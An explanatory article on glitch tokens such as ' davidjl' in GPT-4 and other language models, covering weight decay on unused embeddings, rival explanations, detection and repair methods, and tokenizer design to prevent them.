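- After 100,000 steps, 0.99997^100,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05.

The row has shrunk to about 5% of its starting size. These settings are only illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's. Developers tend to lower the learning rate as training goes on, and if it fell steadily to zero, the row would keep about 22% of its size. Weight decay shrinks every number in the row by the same factor, so the row still points in its random starting direction, which is unrelated to the letters of the name.

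In some models, unused embedding rows stay near their starting values instead of shrinking. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two related open models, were trained with weight decay applied only to weights in use at each step, and that the first version of OLMo, another open model, was trained with no weight decay on its embeddings.

The output embedding does change, because every token in the vocabulary is a candidate at every step. Training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the others. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the output row of a wrong token by −η·p·h, where η is the learning rate, p is the probability the model gave that token and h is the model's internal state. An unused token is never the correct one, so its row receives only these updates. The output rows of all unused tokens therefore move in much the same direction, and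 the model learns never to choose them.

A model with tied embeddings uses the same row for a token's input and output, so that row also receives the output-side training updates. This may be why glitch tokens sit far from the centroid in GPT2-xl, which has tied embeddings, and near it in GPT-J, which has separate input and output tables.

Both problems affect a request to repeat " davidjl", because the token's embedding row contains little or no information and the model has learned never to output the token.

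However, the letters d, j and l recur in the wrong replies. A handful of occurrences of the token in the training text would explain this better than complete absence.

### Rival explanations

There are at least four accounts of why the models failed on this token, and they make different predictions:

| Account | Input embedding of " davidjl" | Same letters as shorter tokens | Continuing an r/counting thread |
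|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI filtered the counting threads out of the training text | Shrunken or near its starting value | Model reads them | Model doesn't write the token |
| The name was common but too predictable to teach anything | Shrunken despite many occurrences | Model reads them | Model writes the token easily |
| The prompt is just an improbable string | Normal | Model fails again | No clear prediction |
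| The model saw the token and learned to ignore it | Trained, unlike those of unused tokens | Model reads them | Model may write the token |

The improbable-string account is the easiest to reject, because GPT-4 read the name once the leading space was removed, even though the text was still almost as improbable. Improbable or incomplete prompts can also cause strange replies, which people sometimes wrongly attribute to glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* cites *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as a report of a glitch token in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the trigger is "see the below" followed by a dash, an incomplete phrase made of ordinary words. The post attributes the replies to Claude treating the phrase as an unfinished prompt and filling in the rest.

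The predictability account comes from a Hacker News comment that Willison quoted in June 2023 as the best theory he had seen. According to this theory, the name appeared so often, and in such predictable contexts, that the model soon had nothing left to learn from it. Training corrections to the token's embedding would then have fallen almost to zero, while weight decay continued to shrink it.

One weakness of this account is that training would start repairing the row if decay damaged it enough to spoil a prediction. The account therefore works only if the model could predict what followed the name without using the name at all. That is conceivable in a thread where two people take turns posting consecutive numbers.

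OLMo provides some evidence against predictability as a general cause. Land and Bartolo were able to compare its input embeddings with token counts from its training text, and the size of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token occurred, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Large numbers of frequent tokens with shrunken embeddings would have broken that pattern, though a single exception could go unnoticed.

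Filtering fits the general pattern better, but it is an inference too, since Radford and colleagues described no separate text for building GPT-2's tokenizer.

Lao Mein, a LessWrong contributor who searched a recreation of GPT-2's training text for glitch tokens, objected in 2024 that most of them were probably not excluded from training. One is a 64-character run of garbled accented letters, which occurs 9,468 times in that text, always on pages from archive.org. When Lao Mein inserted a string of this kind into the middle of "Paris is the capital of", GPT-2 continued the sentence more or less as if the string weren't there. On this view, a model learns to give usernames, spam and encoding errors little weight because they don't help it predict ordinary prose. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* raises the possibility, as a devil's advocate position, that this helps a model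 learn from spam-filled pages.

The objection is a good one against the claim that deliberate filtering caused every glitch token. It is weaker against undertraining, since a token can appear in the training data and still be too rare to learn, as " practition" was with its 13 occurrences. Learned neglect could also explain why GPT-4 acted as if the token were absent, but it doesn't seem to explain why GPT-4 confidently read the token as "jndl".

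Measuring the row for " davidjl" would show whether the token was neglected or unused, and counting how often the name appears in the training text would distinguish filtering from predictability. Outsiders can do neither for GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't released the weights or the training text. They can look up the token in open models that inherited cl100k_base, but those rows come from training by Alibaba, Meta or Stability AI rather than OpenAI.

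### Finding undertrained tokens in open models

With the weights available, Land and Bartolo search for undertrained tokens in three steps.

The method first turns each token into text and tokenizes that text again. If this doesn't give back the token's original number, ordinary text can never produce the token, so the method sets it aside. It also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character.

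Next, they rank the remaining tokens by how unused they look. For models with two tables, the measure is the norm, or length, of the input embedding, and the shortest rows are the most suspect. For tied embeddings, they take the average u of the output rows of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and measure how closely each row eᵢ points in the same direction:

distance(i) = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

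This is the cosine distance, which is 0 for a row pointing in the same direction as u and 1 for a row at right angles to it. A small distance therefore suggests that the token is undertrained.

Finally, they test the top 2% of the ranking with three repetitive prompts. The first shows a device that copies its input, with many worked examples. The second shows an assistant repeatedly giving the same answer about what a phrase means, and the third repeats the token over and over. In these prompts, a normal token becomes almost certain to come next. They confirm a suspect token only if its probability stays below 1% on all three.

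To see how many tokens the 2% cut-off misses, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo and confirmed 191 as undertrained, 175 of which were in the top 2%. The strict threshold also misses some tokens that misbehave in ordinary use but that a model can copy after enough repetition.

The results include a comparison close to a natural experiment, because GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer but were trained on different text. The developers of GPT-NeoX built the tokenizer from The Pile, a public collection of text, and trained their model on the same collection.

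| Model | Confirmed tokens | Tokens tested | Origin of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 | Built from the model's own training text |
| Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 | GPT-NeoX's, with the same training text |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 | GPT-NeoX's, with different training text |
| StableLM2 12B | 138 | 1,997 | cl100k_base, slightly modified |
| Llama 3 8B | 556 | 2,540 | cl100k_base, extended |
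| Llama 3 70B | 462 | 2,540 | cl100k_base, extended |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 2,966 | cl100k_base, extended |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 2,047 | 2,968 | cl100k_base, extended |

(The OLMo count varies between 175 and 179 with the exact measure used for the ranking.)

OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed undertrained tokens as GPT-NeoX. The most natural explanation is a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, though the models also differ in other ways, including how they apply weight decay. Model size can't be the main reason, because Pythia is about as small as OLMo and has only 14.

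The bottom five rows are harder to compare because each developer changed the vocabulary differently. Qwen1.5 32B failed on 83% of the tokens tested, which suggests that many more undertrained tokens lie below the 2% cut-off. Training matters as well as vocabulary. Of the 5,117 tokens tested in each model, 3,161 were confirmed in Google's Gemma 2B and 800 in the larger Gemma 7B.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* studied 7,895 glitch tokens and introduced GlitchHunter, a detection tool that also uses the model's internals, looking for clusters of glitch tokens among the embeddings. Its companion page, *Taxonomy of glitch tokens*, lists "davidjl" as a "letter token", meaning a string of letters that forms no recognisable word. This category doesn't explain why the token fails.

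*GlitchMiner* (Wu et al., 2026) relies less on the positions of the embeddings. It searches for the tokens that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain, and uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to try. Across ten models from five families, it found glitch tokens more accurately than earlier methods and with fewer queries.

### Searching closed models

None of this works directly on GPT-4, so early searchers had to prompt the chatbot. In May 2023, Martin Fell covered tokens 70,000 to 97,999 of cl100k_base in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*. He asked ChatGPT to repeat lists of tokens and used a script to compare its replies with the originals. He tried lists of 20 to 400 tokens and settled on 200, because ChatGPT tended to refuse longer lists or switch to unrelated words partway through.

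Fell then tested each missing token separately. He asked ChatGPT to repeat it in two fresh conversations, to spell it and to say what it meant. He listed 38 tokens that ChatGPT could hardly repeat and 11 more that it seemed to read as a different word each time. His range ended just before " davidjl", which Yedidia had already found in the last part of the vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo could take candidate tokens from open models that share cl100k_base, which shortened the search. They ask the model to reformat Python code so that each item in a list called "passwords" is on its own line, and warn it never to change the values or the application will break. This encourages the model to copy strange strings exactly instead of correcting them. Each item can also start with a label, so that a token's leading space falls in the middle of the string, where the model is less likely to drop it.

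Every tested OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed to copy many of these strings correctly. The models often couldn't tell their wrong copies from the originals afterwards, much as GPT-4 had confused "jdl" with "jspb" when Goodside prompted it.

They had only a tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 2, so they picked long tokens contained in even longer ones. Some of these caused failures in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to do so in the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a new tokenizer.

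### Glitch tokens in models from 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* reported a similar search of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Filtering out tokens with Chinese or broken characters left 70,698, and the model was asked to repeat each of them twice. Many failures were fragments that the model completed, such as "CHANTABILITY", which it turned into "MERCHANTABILITY". Others were words from Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

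The closest parallel to " davidjl" is a small group of tokens that the post compares to blank slates. The model replaced these tokens with a plausible word from the context, with nothing, or with a copy of the previous word. The post suggests that their embeddings contain no information, which would explain this behaviour. R1, the reasoning model built on V3, sometimes treated a glitch token as the special token that ends its reasoning, and stopped.

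OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, let outsiders examine embeddings for its newer vocabulary for the first time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the models' tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and has 201,088 tokens. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Lennart Finke measured the norm of every embedding row and found about 936 with a norm of around 2, whereas the largest norms exceed 200. The rows with small norms belong to reserved special tokens and a few single bytes, whose embeddings probably shrank through weight decay because the tokens never occurred in training.

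Finke also found that the vocabulary contains many phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Some of these have very long rows, so a search for short rows would miss them. Finke asked GPT-5, which uses the same family of tokenizers, to translate about 50 of the phrases, four times each. It got some right every time and others never. Claude 4 translated all of them, so the phrases aren't hard to understand. The OpenAI models tended to do better on phrases with more search results on GitHub, which again suggests that exposure in training matters.

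GPT-5 also failed to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population" and replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it. Undertraining is evidently a matter of degree, and checking the norm of the input embedding finds only the extreme cases.

Reports about the newest models need to be checked individually. *GlitchPatch* cites a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop in GPT-6. A loop alone doesn't identify a glitch token, since DeepSeek's models can fall into one without any glitch token in the prompt.

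The published totals also depend heavily on the definition. The broad definition in *GlitchPatch* flags 22,026 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of this fortyfold difference comes from the tests rather than from growth in the problem.

### Repairing a finished model

A developer who finds a glitch token after training could delete the merge that creates it, so that the tokenizer uses shorter tokens instead. *GlitchPatch* tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B. Deleting the merges repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but broke so many normal tokens that both models had more failures than before. In Qwen, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer uses it to build "Infrastructure".

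*GlitchPatch* avoids this by leaving the tokenizer unchanged and replacing each glitch token with its best split only after tokenization. Across ten models, this repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average without breaking any normal ones.

Three methods that intervene inside the model did less well in the same comparison. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component, repaired 71%. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit, which rewrites the faulty embeddings and repaired 58%. GlitchProber, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, repaired 25%.

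The replacement table works only for the model it was built for, so a developer has to rebuild it after any further training. Building the table took about two hours at most on eight data-centre processors. Some tokens, including 5% of those in Qwen3.8 27B, have no shorter equivalent and can't be repaired this way.

### Preventing the problem

It is simpler to keep such tokens out of the vocabulary in the first place. Land and Bartolo recommend matching the tokenizer's sample to the model's training text and cleaning both in exactly the same way. A developer who drops a forum from the training text should also drop it from the tokenizer's sample. They also advise looking for undertrained tokens after a small training run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change.

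Even if the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text, one prolific source could still add a token to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count, and Chizhov and colleagues have since built a tokenizer that favours merges found in many sources. In their code data, the number of separate projects containing a token predicted undertraining better than the number of programming languages did.

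Whether a limit per source would have excluded " davidjl" depends largely on what counts as a source. The name probably occurred in thousands of r/counting threads, so a limit per page might not have excluded it, but a limit per forum probably would have.

Word fragments need a different remedy, because pieces such as "verride" and "urrent" occur in many projects. *Pruned BPE* (2026) runs the usual merges but excludes tokens that serve mainly to build longer ones from the final vocabulary, and gives their places to other strings. *LiteToken* (2026) does something similar for existing models, without retraining, by splitting leftover fragments back into the tokens they came from. Neither method targets a complete name like " davidjl", though both could remove fragments of it.

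Developers can also delete unused tokens, which makes the model smaller. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026), a paper on trimming models for personal devices, warns that the tokenizer can build a token only if it can still build both of the parts that merge into it. A safe trim therefore keeps the parts of every remaining token, and the parts of those parts. " davidjl" should be easy to remove under this rule, because pre-tokenization splits off the "123" and longer tokens probably don't contain the name.
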